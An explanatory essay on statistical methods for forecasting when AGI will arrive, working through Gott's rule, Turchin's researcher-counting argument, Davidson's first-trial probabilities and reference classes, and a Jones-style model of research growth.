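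Caves finds the same cancellation in Gott's argument about time. Something that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be in progress when a visitor arrives at a random time. An earlier derivation of Gott's rule, which Gott endorsed, counted the evidence from the thing's age but left out this factor. When Caves includes it, the visitor's belief about the total duration is the prior with every duration shorter than the current age ruled out.

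The self-indication assumption is controversial because it can make someone very confident, without any further evidence, that enormous numbers of people exist. But the case against treating a forecaster as a typical entrant doesn't depend on it. Consider someone born in 1995 who joined the field in 2018. They were about as likely to join if AGI is coming in 2030 as if it is coming in 2060, since people who will join in the 2040s have no effect on who joined in 2018. So the fact that they joined isn't evidence for either date. The exception is if many people joined in 2018 because AGI was visibly getting closer, but then the evidence is the progress that attracted them, and their rank among entrants adds nothing to it.

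The 1/k result requires a particular prior on the total, N. If one accepts that the forecaster is a random entrant, the prior must be proportional to 1/N, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of totals. If one rejects this and follows Caves, the prior must be proportional to 1/N², which gives much less weight to large totals.

Sevilla and Erdil added a virtual success to their time-invariant rule, which changes the prior on the total wait, N, from 1/N to 1/N². Assuming that the forecaster is a typical entrant has exactly the same effect on the forecast. Both assumptions give less weight to very long waits, and neither is based on evidence about AI.

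Caves calls Gott's rule the best bet when one can't identify any time scale for the thing in question, but he objects that one usually can. A woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday doesn't have the one-in-three chance of living past 150 that the rule would give her, because everyone knows roughly how long people live. For AI, the question is whether we know anything about how much work a project of this kind takes.

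### Who counts as an entrant?

The forecast depends heavily on who counts as an entrant. Turchin gives growth figures for several groups. The waits below come from applying the doubling formula to those figures, assuming growth continues at the same rate.

| Who or what is counted | Growth that Turchin reports | Wait for a 50% chance | Wait for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of machine learning at major universities | Tenfold, 2007–2017 | 3 years | 10 years |
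| AI-related papers | Ninefold, 1996–2017 | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| People interested in this kind of reasoning | Doubling every 5–10 years | 5–10 years | 17–33 years |

The last group is included because Turchin suggests that the relevant observers may be people who ask when AGI will arrive and know about such arguments. A participant in the 2021 discussion of Davidson's report made a similar suggestion. The idea has some appeal because only those people will use the forecast. But it means the date of AGI depends on how popular a topic in philosophy is.

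*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) makes fun of this. The doomsday argument, the best-known relative of Gott's, predicts how long humanity will last from a person's place in the order of human births. The parody counts 44 mentions of it on the online forum LessWrong in the sixteen years since the forum began, and so predicts another 44 by 2041 and none after that. Turchin had earlier done much the same calculation for people who believe the argument, and got 2043.

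The parody also forbids its readers from replying with the next calculation in the series, because the first person to reply is not at a random point in time. Turchin makes the same exception for Brandon Carter, the physicist who first thought of the doomsday argument and so couldn't have been a random member of the group that knew about it. It's hard to see where such exceptions stop, since someone who joins AI because of a breakthrough they have just read about is not at a random point either.

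### What ends when the list ends?

Forecasters can at most infer from their place in the list how many names are still to come, not why the list will end. People might stop entering AI research because AGI has arrived, funding has run out, the field has split into others with new names, or there is a war. Turchin accepts part of this, and concludes that being late in the list points either to AGI in the 2020s or to some other global catastrophe. Any probability assigned to the other endings has to be subtracted from the 50% for AGI.

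Slower growth also lengthens the forecast. If a field has been doubling every five years and annual entry then stays at its present level, the wait for a 50% chance of AGI rises only from five years to about seven, because a field that has grown so fast already takes in many people each year. But the wait for a 90% chance rises from 17 years to 65. The participant who proposed the forecast granted that *AI winters*, the periods when interest and funding collapsed, would weaken it.

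Turchin's paper contains another forecast based on the number of people entering the field, which avoids most of these problems because it doesn't treat anyone as a random observer. Turchin assumes that AGI depends on one crucial idea and that each researcher has a small chance of finding it. Based on some polls, Turchin also assumes that AGI would arrive by the end of the century if the field had stayed at its 2012 size. But if the number of researchers grows tenfold each decade, they do the same amount of work much sooner, and Turchin estimates that AGI would arrive in 2022–2027.

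The arithmetic is correct. With tenfold growth each decade, 88 years of work at the 2012 level takes about 13 years, which leads to 2025. (Turchin also gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, but tenfold growth in a decade means doubling every three.) The 88-year figure is the weak point, because the people polled presumably expected the field to grow, so their date already included some of the speed-up that Turchin then applied again. Turchin adds that returns diminish because nobody can read all the new papers, and that many of the ideas behind deep learning had existed since at least the 1990s but couldn't be tested until better hardware was available.

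### Does the argument prove too much?

One critic in the 2018 discussion objected that the Copernican forecast would give about the same answer for any event that ends something begun in the last century. Someone else replied that the forecast simply applies the Copernican principle, and that the principle isn't always the best approach.

That reply concedes a lot, and counting people makes the problem worse. It gives any field that doubles every five years a 50% chance of reaching its goal in the next five, whether the goal is a better battery or a cure for ageing. Within AI, it gives the same forecast for every goal the field hasn't reached yet. A system that matches people at every cognitive task for the same cost as a human, and one that does so for a thousandth of the cost, would both get a 50% chance within five years, even though the second is clearly harder. To give them different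 chances, a forecaster needs some idea of how hard each one is, which a place in the order of entry doesn't provide.

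## How do past technologies set the starting probability?

Davidson uses the record of other ambitious projects to estimate how hard AGI is to build. He keeps Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that are either fixed in Laplace's rule or absent from it.

Davidson's forecast depends on four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first trial before seeing any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%. The other inputs are the number of virtual successes, which controls how much each failure lowers the estimated probability, the start date and the definition of a trial. Davidson first defines a trial as one calendar year of sustained AI research, so a year in which the field had shut down wouldn't count. He then considers trials based on research effort.

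### The update formula

In place of the one success and one failure that Laplace's rule adds before the real trials, the forecaster can imagine any number of earlier trials, including fractions of a trial. Suppose that v of them are successes and that the first-trial probability is 1/N. The successes must then make up 1/N of the imagined trials, so there are v × N imagined trials in total. After n real failures, v of the vN + n trials are successes, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

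v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Davidson calls this E(p), the expected value of p, where p is the unknown chance of success in each trial. He illustrates it with a visitor to an unfamiliar country who sees no rain in the first ten days. With one virtual success, a visitor who had expected rain on half of all days lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/12. A visitor who had expected rain on one day in fifty lowers it only from 1/50 to 1/60, because ten dry days are no surprise to someone who thought rain was rare.

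For AGI, take a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failed years. The chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance that the next sixteen years all fail is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

The same cancellation gives the median. Before any failures, and with one virtual success, the chance that the first m trials all fail is:

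(N − 1)/(N − 1 + m)

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years, so 1/300 gives a 50% chance within 299 years. This makes the input much easier to think about, since more people have a view about how long such projects take than about the first year of AI research. With half a virtual success and the same first-trial probability, the chance of success within 300 years is about 42%.

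Forecasters can also use the formula in reverse to turn a track record into a first-trial probability. Suppose people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within twenty years, a figure Davidson made up as an illustration. Three quarters then remain unsolved after twenty trials, so (N − 1)/(N + 19) is 3/4, which makes N 61 and the first-trial probability 1/61.

### Technologies that a field set out to build

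Davidson considers the most relevant reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. He calls a technology feasible if a large share of experts expect it to be possible eventually and a reasonable share think it may be possible within a few decades.

Ideally, one would collect many such fields and count how often they succeed, but Davidson took the easier approach of listing successful advances. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives each advance a date when people had barely started and a date when they had got a long way. In 1789 leading chemists doubted Lavoisier's list of elements, and by 1871 Mendeleev had published the periodic table. In 1930 nobody knew about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 there was an atom bomb. The first commercial steam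 engine dates from 1712, and steam supplied 80% of power in the United States by 1860. The eleven advances took between 15 and 148 years, with a median of 75 and a mean of 78.

If AGI is like these examples, its first-trial probability should be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson takes 1/50 as an optimistic estimate for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster examples.

His conservative estimate is 1/300. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list and may require several separate breakthroughs. It may also arrive as thousands of specialised systems, and covering every human task that way could easily take more than a century. Fields where researchers explore freely may also succeed more often than fields with a goal named in advance. The largest correction is for selection bias. He picked the examples knowing that they had succeeded, so he divides the first-trial probability by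 three to allow for the failures he left out.

Dividing by three lowers the chance of success within a century from 50% to 25%. The right reduction depends on how many ambitious projects fail, which the list does not show. Nine of the eleven examples took less than a hundred years, so a 25% chance within a century would be about right if three in ten such projects eventually succeed. If only one in ten succeeds, the same reasoning gives a first-trial probability of about 1/1100 and a 1.3% chance of AGI by 2036.

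Davidson has two reasons for not correcting further. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still working on the problem, and researchers would probably have abandoned a hopeless goal. Second, most experts think AGI is possible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, although it doesn't show that people can build it from other materials. These points are reasonable, but a field can survive for decades on useful by-products without achieving its original goal.

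Four of the examples (steam engines, solar panels, electrification, and the growth from the first digital computer to three billion internet users) measure how long a technology took to spread after someone had built it. Without them, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61, which would favour a slightly higher first-trial probability. But several of the remaining examples weren't goals that anyone had set. The list dates the Standard Model of particle physics from 1895, before physicists knew about electrons, so nobody can have been aiming at it. Goals that a field announced in advance could have a much worse record.

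Davidson argues that it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of success in its first hundred years, or less than 1% in its first thirty. This sets a lower bound of 1/3000 on the first-trial probability. The bound is a judgement, and he would probably set it higher, at 1/1000.

### Technologies that people were trying to build in 2020

Researchers are working on other ambitious technologies besides AGI. In the 2021 online discussion of the report, a commenter pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that keep extending life, and Davidson agreed. A forecaster who gives each of these a high first-trial probability will expect an implausible number of them to arrive soon.

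Davidson turns this into an upper bound on the first-trial probability. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. From this he gets a probability below 1/100. Someone who expects fewer than 0.25 would need a probability below 1/300.

His figures are roughly what the formula gives if all ten fields are as old as AI. After 64 failed trials, a field with a first-trial probability of 1/100 has a 5.8% chance of success in the next decade, so the expected number of successes among the ten is 0.58. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the expected number is 0.27.

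The bound is very sensitive to the length of the list. Keeping the expected number below 0.5 requires a first-trial probability below about 1/130 with ten technologies of AI's age, but only below about 1/27 with five. The bound also depends on a guess about how many transformative technologies the next decade will bring, which is close to the question the forecaster was trying to answer. Davidson thinks this comparison is highly relevant in principle but puts very little trust in its numbers. The comparison is best used to check that the method doesn't give absurd results elsewhere.

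### Developments that transformed work

People sometimes object that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson's third reference class, technological developments that transformed work and society, quantifies this objection. AGI in a given year can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind in that year, so the frequency of such developments puts an upper limit on the annual probability of AGI.

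Davidson assumes there have been two. If he spread them evenly over, say, ten thousand years of history, the annual chance would be 1 in 5,000. But technology advances much faster now than in ancient times, so he makes each year's chance proportional to that year's technological progress. This concentrates the probability in recent years and gives a ceiling of about 1 in 130 for the first-trial probability.

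Two events are very little evidence, and adding or removing one would change the ceiling by about half. If AGI would automate nearly all cognitive work, then arguably no past event has had a comparable effect, and the class is empty. Davidson rates this comparison as somewhat informative.

### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty. Davidson reports the result as about a 1/170 chance that an unsolved conjecture will be solved in the next year of research.

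Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four classes, because mathematicians record when each one was posed and when it was proved. The record also includes conjectures that remain open, so this class avoids much of the selection bias in the list of technologies. But Davidson considers it the least informative class, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

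A smaller mismatch is that 1/170 seems to be a rate for unsolved conjectures in general, many of which had already been open for years. If conjectures become less likely to be solved the longer they stay open, as the update formula assumes for AGI, the rate in the first year should be higher than the average. A forecaster who uses 1/170 as the first-trial probability and then lowers it for 64 years of failure is probably counting some of the difficulty twice.

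### From the four classes to 4%

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
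| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson doesn't combine these with a formula. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and prefers the upper part, with a central estimate of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend.

He has another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. If there is initially a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure raise that chance to about 94% under Laplace's rule. They would still raise it to 67% with a first-trial probability of 1/10, but only to 29% with 1/100.

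These are the results with one virtual success and a start date of 1956:

| First-trial probability | Success within first 50 years | Success within first 100 years | AGI by 2036, if none by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The central estimate is therefore about 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 9%. Epoch AI's guide to the model mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but that probability is about a third of 1%. If 2026 ends without AGI, the formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the remaining ten years.

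In this model, the failures so far have little influence on the forecast. A forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given any sixteen-year period a 5.1% chance before seeing a single failure, and 64 failures lower this only to 4.2%. So to justify a probability much lower than 5% for AGI by 2036, someone needs to have believed from the start that the project would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures since 1956 don't lower the probability enough.

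In the 2021 discussion, Davidson admitted that knowing about the failures may have influenced his choice of range. If so, the forecast counts them twice, once in the first-trial probability and again in the update, and is too low.

### Changing the start date

Besides 1956 and 2000, Davidson considers starting the count in 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, or in 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would finish automating it.

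If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, there have been about 7,000 failures and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. But a year of the Bronze Age contributed much less to technology than a year of the twentieth century, so it shouldn't count as a full trial. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by world economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, which stands in for technological progress at the frontier. If the average year since 1956 has a weight of one, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to 168, 220 and 139 trials respectively.

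| First-trial probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC, equal weights | From 5000 BC, early years down-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% | 4.0–5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% | 2.7–3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 1.2–1.3% |

With the weights, even a first-trial probability of 50% gives only a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036. An early start date therefore matters most to forecasters who are otherwise optimistic and little to those who already expected a long wait.

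Moving the start date earlier can have the same effect as lowering the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a forecaster who started at 1/300 and has seen 139 failures by 1956 has the same beliefs as one who starts in 1956 at 1/439, and both will respond in the same way to later failures. So anyone who takes the ancient start date seriously can keep 1956 as the start date and choose a somewhat lower first-trial probability.

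### Changing the number of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes reflects how sure the forecaster is about the difficulty of the task. Hájek and Strasser, two of the report's reviewers, helped Davidson connect this confidence to reference classes. AGI loosely resembles several classes that differ a lot from each other, which favours using few virtual successes. The forecaster would have reason to use many if AGI closely resembled one class whose members had all taken about the same time.

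Davidson chooses a range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes by asking how much a run of failures should change someone's estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 failures lower the estimate to 1/600, which seems too low because 50 failures in a row were more likely than not even if the chance per trial was 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, 100 failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which seems too high because a run that long had just a 37% chance at 1/100 per trial.

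Within his range, the number of virtual successes makes little difference to the forecast for 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. With 1/100, it falls from 8.9% to 6.4%. But with half a virtual success, a forecaster who thinks AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving within a century would need to raise the first-trial probability to around 1/50, and the forecast would then be 8%.

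The number of virtual successes matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. After allowing for different start dates and numbers of virtual successes, Davidson widens his range for 2036 to between 1% and 10% but keeps his central estimate at 4%.

### Choosing the reference class

AGI is at once a hard problem in computer science, a technology, the stated aim of a research field and a form of automation, and these classes have different success rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference-class problem*. The choice matters far more here than the start date or the number of virtual successes, because moving the starting probability from 1/3000 to 1/50 makes AGI by 2036 more than twenty times as likely.

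Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems, the time between conceiving a technology and realising it, and very hard ancient ambitions. The last would change the result most. Their examples are immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only one. If people had pursued each for 3,000 years, that record would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/15,000 and a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2036.

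The moon landing also suggests that this calculation is flawed, because for most of the 3,000 years nobody was doing anything that Davidson would count as a trial. People dreamed of flying to the moon for millennia, but they got there within seventy years of the first controlled flights. It is better to compare AGI with ambitions that had acquired a serious research field. That is Davidson's preferred class, which still has the problem that it leaves out failures.

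He defends using several classes because many weak arguments can together narrow the range, even if none is convincing alone. This works best when the errors are independent, but he chose the classes, supplied most of the numbers and decided how much each should count. He acknowledges this, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. The comparisons therefore give little reason to prefer 1/300 to 1/100 or 1/1000.

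Reference classes also only partly distinguish easier goals from harder ones. A forecaster would choose different classes for a grandmaster-level chess program and for a system far more intelligent than any human, and so would get different forecasts. But words like "ambitious" and "serious" are too vague to separate goals that are closer in difficulty. Davidson accepts that his estimate would probably be the same for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI.

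### Was there ever a first trial?

In an online discussion of the model, one critic argued that the history of a technology has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability from which we could infer anything about all the later ones. This is a fair complaint about the name. Nobody can say what it would have meant for AI research to succeed in its first year, and the true chance was surely far below 1/300.

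But Davidson gets his number by asking how likely success is within fifty or a hundred years and working back to the first-trial probability that gives this answer, not by thinking about that year. We could describe the same forecast without trials, as a probability curve for the total time AGI will take, with a median of 299 years. The critic would still have reason to question the shape of the curve, which is highest at the start, but would no longer have reason to question what the input means.

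### Alchemy and the Messiah

Davidson argues that a method that gives AGI a 4% chance within sixteen years need not give similar chances to wild events such as the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, because each would need very different inputs. No serious scientific field is working on either, so the main argument for a substantial first-trial probability is missing. People have been trying to turn lead into gold for a very long time, which means an early start date and many failures. Few people work on it now, so there will be few new trials if trials depend on effort. A forecaster should also start with much more weight on such things being impossible.

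The method works poorly for some other events. A large settlement on Mars would require years of visible preparation, so the absence of such preparation today rules out a settlement in the near future. Davidson would instead forecast when the preparations will become obvious, as Fallenstein and Mennen did for AGI.

These replies show that the model can avoid absurd forecasts, but not that it would have done so without help, because the person choosing the inputs already knows which answers would be absurd. Davidson is open about adjusting in both directions, and sometimes uses his sense of a reasonable forecast to constrain the inputs. That is a sensible way to reach a considered opinion, but it makes a plausible result weak evidence that the method works.

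### The missing backtest

A better test would be to apply the method to forecasts whose outcomes are known. Davidson suggests listing the things people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have given them well-calibrated probabilities. He also suggests collecting technological predictions from 1850 to 1920 that seemed highly ambitious or crazy at the time and counting how many came true. He left both for future work.

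Even a fairly short list could be informative. Suppose someone found forty goals that serious fields had announced at least a century ago, chosen without regard to whether they were later reached. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, we would expect the fields to have reached about twenty of them within a hundred years, compared with about ten at 1/300 and between three and four at 1/1000. The count would be less precise than these figures suggest, since fields often succeed or fail together, but it would replace the guess about selection bias with a measurement.

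## How does growth in the number of researchers change the probability?

The 4.2% forecast for AGI by 2036 counts each year since 1956 as one trial, regardless of how many people worked on AI that year. Davidson's researcher-based forecast uses the same assumption about how hard AGI is but counts research work instead of years. AI research has grown faster than research in general, and this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 7.9%.

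How much the forecast probability should rise depends on how much each extra researcher adds to the chance of success. If a field with ten times as many people were ten times as likely to succeed each year, the increase could be much larger. Davidson uses a model from growth economics in which each additional researcher-year counts for less as the total grows.

### Jones's model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research advances technology. Applied to AI, it is:

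dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if earlier advances make each researcher more productive, as better tools might, and negative if they make each researcher less productive, perhaps because people find the easiest ideas first.

Suppose A has quadrupled. If φ is 1, each researcher adds four times as much per year as before, so the same number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate. If φ is 0.5, each researcher adds only twice as much, and the percentage growth rate halves. If φ is −1, each adds a quarter as much, and the rate falls to a sixteenth. Whenever φ is below 1, a field needs more and more researchers to sustain the same percentage growth.

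Davidson adds to Jones's equation the assumptions that φ is below 1 and that each 1% rise in A has a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Together they imply that each 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing AGI.

To see why, divide both sides of the equation by A^φ:

(dA/dt)/A^φ = δ × L

Now add up each side over all the years so far. On the right, the number of researchers in each year adds up to the cumulative researcher-years, R. On the left, calculus gives a power of A:

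A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δ × R

Solving for A gives:

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k is another constant. If R rises by 1%, A is multiplied by 1.01^m, whatever the value of R. For example, if φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and each 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. That is almost exactly two rises of 1% in A, and by the second assumption each of these has the same chance of producing AGI. So every 1% rise in R has the same chance too.

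The proof fails if φ is 1 or more. If φ is exactly 1, every researcher-year raises A by the same percentage. If φ is above 1, that percentage rises with each researcher-year, so quickly that A becomes infinite after a finite amount of research.

Going from no research to the first researcher-year takes infinitely many increases of 1%, which would make AGI certain at once. A footnote in the original Open Philanthropy edition of the report avoids this problem by assuming that the field was already growing steadily in 1956, so some relevant work had come before. For example, if the field had ten researchers in 1956 and had always grown by 11% a year, it would already have accumulated about 90 researcher-years of work.

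### Is φ below 1?

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measured US research effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of male college graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year.

If φ were 1, technology should now be advancing 23 times as fast in percentage terms. Instead, growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, has slowed somewhat, and growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

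One possible explanation is that the economy now has more kinds of products, with no more researchers working on each. To check this, Bloom and colleagues also studied individual technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

They summarise each case with a number, β, which equals 1 − φ. The other columns below follow from it.

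| What the research improved | β | φ | Rise in A from 1% more cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | −2.4 | 0.3% |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Corn yields, two measures of research | 4.5 and 7.2 | −3.5 and −6.2 | 0.2% and 0.1% |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9% |
| Cotton yields, two measures of research | 2.5 and −0.9 | −1.5 and 1.9 | 0.4%; the proof fails for the second |

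φ is below 1 in every case except one of the two cotton measures. The values differ a lot, partly because they depend on how one measures technology. Measuring chips by the square root of the number of transistors, for example, would give a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2 from the same history. These differences don't affect Davidson's forecast, which requires only that φ be below 1.

None of these cases is AI, but an OpenAI analysis that Davidson uses for another purpose allows a rough estimate for AI software. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once in the same period. This makes m a little over 5 and φ about 0.8, close to the value for chips.

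This estimate is not Davidson's. It is based on a single test and attributes all the progress to the researchers, although their computing power for experiments was also growing. It still suggests that AI software could improve very quickly even with a φ below 1.

Research productivity may also rise in a young field before it falls. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of research publications, and found that productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. If AI research is still becoming more productive, the long-run decline in other fields is a poor guide to the next ten years.

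### Three definitions of a trial

Davidson compares three ways of turning research into trials. They differ in how quickly extra research loses its value.

| One trial | When extra research adds less | Trials per year if the workforce grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Never | Rise exponentially |
| A 1% rise in the researchers working in a given year | Within each year, but not from one year to the next | Rise by the same amount each year |
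| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | Within each year and from one year to the next | Stay constant |

The second definition is the least intuitive. It counts each year's trials as the number of 1% increases needed to grow from one researcher to that year's workforce. A workforce of 10,000 gives 926 trials, only twice as many as the 463 from a workforce of 100. The count starts over each year, regardless of how much research the field has already done. Davidson thinks the results look plausible, but he can't derive the definition from Jones's model in any simple way.

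The first definition follows from Jones's model if φ is exactly 1, but Davidson sees no evidence that it is. He says the definition would also follow if each equal absolute rise in A, rather than each 1% rise, had the same chance of producing AGI. By the algebra above, this is true only if φ is exactly 0. Davidson also finds this assumption unappealing, because it makes each successive 1% rise in A more likely than the last to produce AGI, and impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent in this way.

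His other objection is that the first definition implies too much confidence about the date. Take two forecasters who in 1956 both gave AGI a 25% chance within a hundred years, and who both expected the workforce to grow by 11% a year. With one virtual success, their forecasts would be:

| One trial | AGI in 2021–2036, if none before | AGI in 2037–2056, if none before |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 3.2% | 22% |
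| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 4.2% | 5.0% |

These figures are a new calculation, but they show a pattern that Davidson describes. Because most of the research happens in the last few decades, counting single researcher-years can give very low probabilities for decades and then a sudden peak, so it doesn't always raise the probability that AGI arrives soon. Someone who has no idea whether AGI needs a thousand researcher-years or a billion has no reason to expect it in one particular twenty-year period.

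Another flaw in the first definition is that repeated failure doesn't lower the probability of success. After a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, the chance of achieving it in the next year would be the same as before. The typical-entrant argument has the same flaw, for the same reason.

Davidson therefore prefers the third definition. It fits Jones's model, spreads the probability over many orders of magnitude of effort, and lowers the estimated chance of success as failures accumulate. It is also consistent with the history of research in general, since the number of scientists has grown exponentially since about 1950 without a clear increase in the pace of innovation.

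Counting researcher-years ignores any benefit from spreading work over time. Ten people working for ten years add as many researcher-years as a hundred people working for one year, but the ten have much longer to learn from their results.

### From 4.2% to 7.9%

A forecast based on this definition needs its own first-trial probability. One could estimate this from how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took, but Davidson leaves that to future work. Instead, he converts his calendar-year estimate using two growth rates.

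The *expected growth rate* is the rate at which a typical research field grows. The calendar-year estimate came from fields that were growing, so it already includes some growth in the number of researchers. Davidson uses 4.3% a year, the figure for all research in the United States. He chooses the first-trial probability so that the forecast would be the same as before if the AI field had grown at this rate.

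The *actual growth rate* is that of AI itself. Davidson uses 11% a year, mainly because of the growth in published papers.

A field that grows by 4.3% a year has about 4.2 rises of 1% each year. The calendar-year estimate of 1/300 therefore becomes about 1/1,270 for each 1% rise. At 11% growth there are about 10.5 such rises a year, which makes 671 failed trials from 1956 to the end of 2020 and another 168 trials by the end of 2036. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by then is:

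168/(1,270 + 671 + 168)

This is about 8.0%. Davidson's own program gives 7.9%.

The calculation is easier to follow if the unit is a year of typical research. Let k be the number of typical years of research that AI completes in one calendar year:

k = ln(1.11)/ln(1.043)

This is about 2.5. (The logarithms count rises of equal percentage.) By the end of 2020, AI had done the equivalent of 64k, or about 159, years of typical research. By the end of 2036, it will have done 80k, or about 198. The update formula then gives:

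P = 16k/(300 + 80k)

This closed formula is not in Davidson's report, but it reproduces his results to within about a tenth of a percentage point. These are his figures for AGI by 2036, with a column for each first-trial probability per calendar year:

| Yearly growth in AI researchers | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (trials are calendar years) | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
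| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

He takes a range of 2% to 15% from this table. If AI research had grown by only 3% a year, more slowly than research in general, the forecast would be lower than the one based on the number of years.

### Why growth alone can't push the forecast above 20%

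Although AI's growth gives it 2.5 times as many trials per year as a typical field, the forecast probability of AGI only roughly doubles. The additional trials before 2036 would by themselves raise the probability from 4.2% to 9.8%. But faster growth also means that more trials had already failed by 2020, as many as a typical field would have in 159 years instead of 64. Counting these extra failures lowers the probability to 8.0%.

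Steady growth can raise the probability only so far, because as k increases, the 300 in the formula matters less and P approaches 16/80, or 20%. Even if the number of AI researchers had doubled every year since 1956, the formula would give only a 16% chance of AGI by 2036. At that rate, a field that began with ten people would have needed more researchers than there are people on Earth within about thirty years.

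The limit is the same 20% that Laplace's rule gives with each year as a trial. In both cases, there have been so many failures that the forecaster's original view of the difficulty no longer matters, and the forecast depends only on how the next 16 years compare with the previous 64. Davidson notes that very high first-trial probabilities lead to the same limit, but applying this limit to workforce growth is new. With each researcher-year as a trial, Laplace's rule gives 81% at the same 11% growth, because most of the researcher-years up to 2036 are still to come.

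The exact limit depends on two of the model's other inputs:

- **Start date.** Counting from 2000 removes 44 years of failures. The formula's limit becomes 16/36, or 44%. Davidson's central forecast rises from 8% to 10%, and the top of his range from 15% to 25%.
- **Virtual successes.** With half a virtual success, failures count for more, and the limit falls to about 11%. Davidson's central forecast falls to 5.8% and the top of his range to 8.8%.

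Davidson takes both possibilities seriously and treats them as roughly cancelling out, so he keeps his central estimate at 8%.

With these inputs fixed, the forecast can exceed the limit only if growth accelerates, so that the field does much more research relative to its past than steady growth would produce. If growth was 11% a year up to 2020, a forecast above 20% would require cumulative researcher-years to rise about 125-fold by 2036, or by 35% a year.

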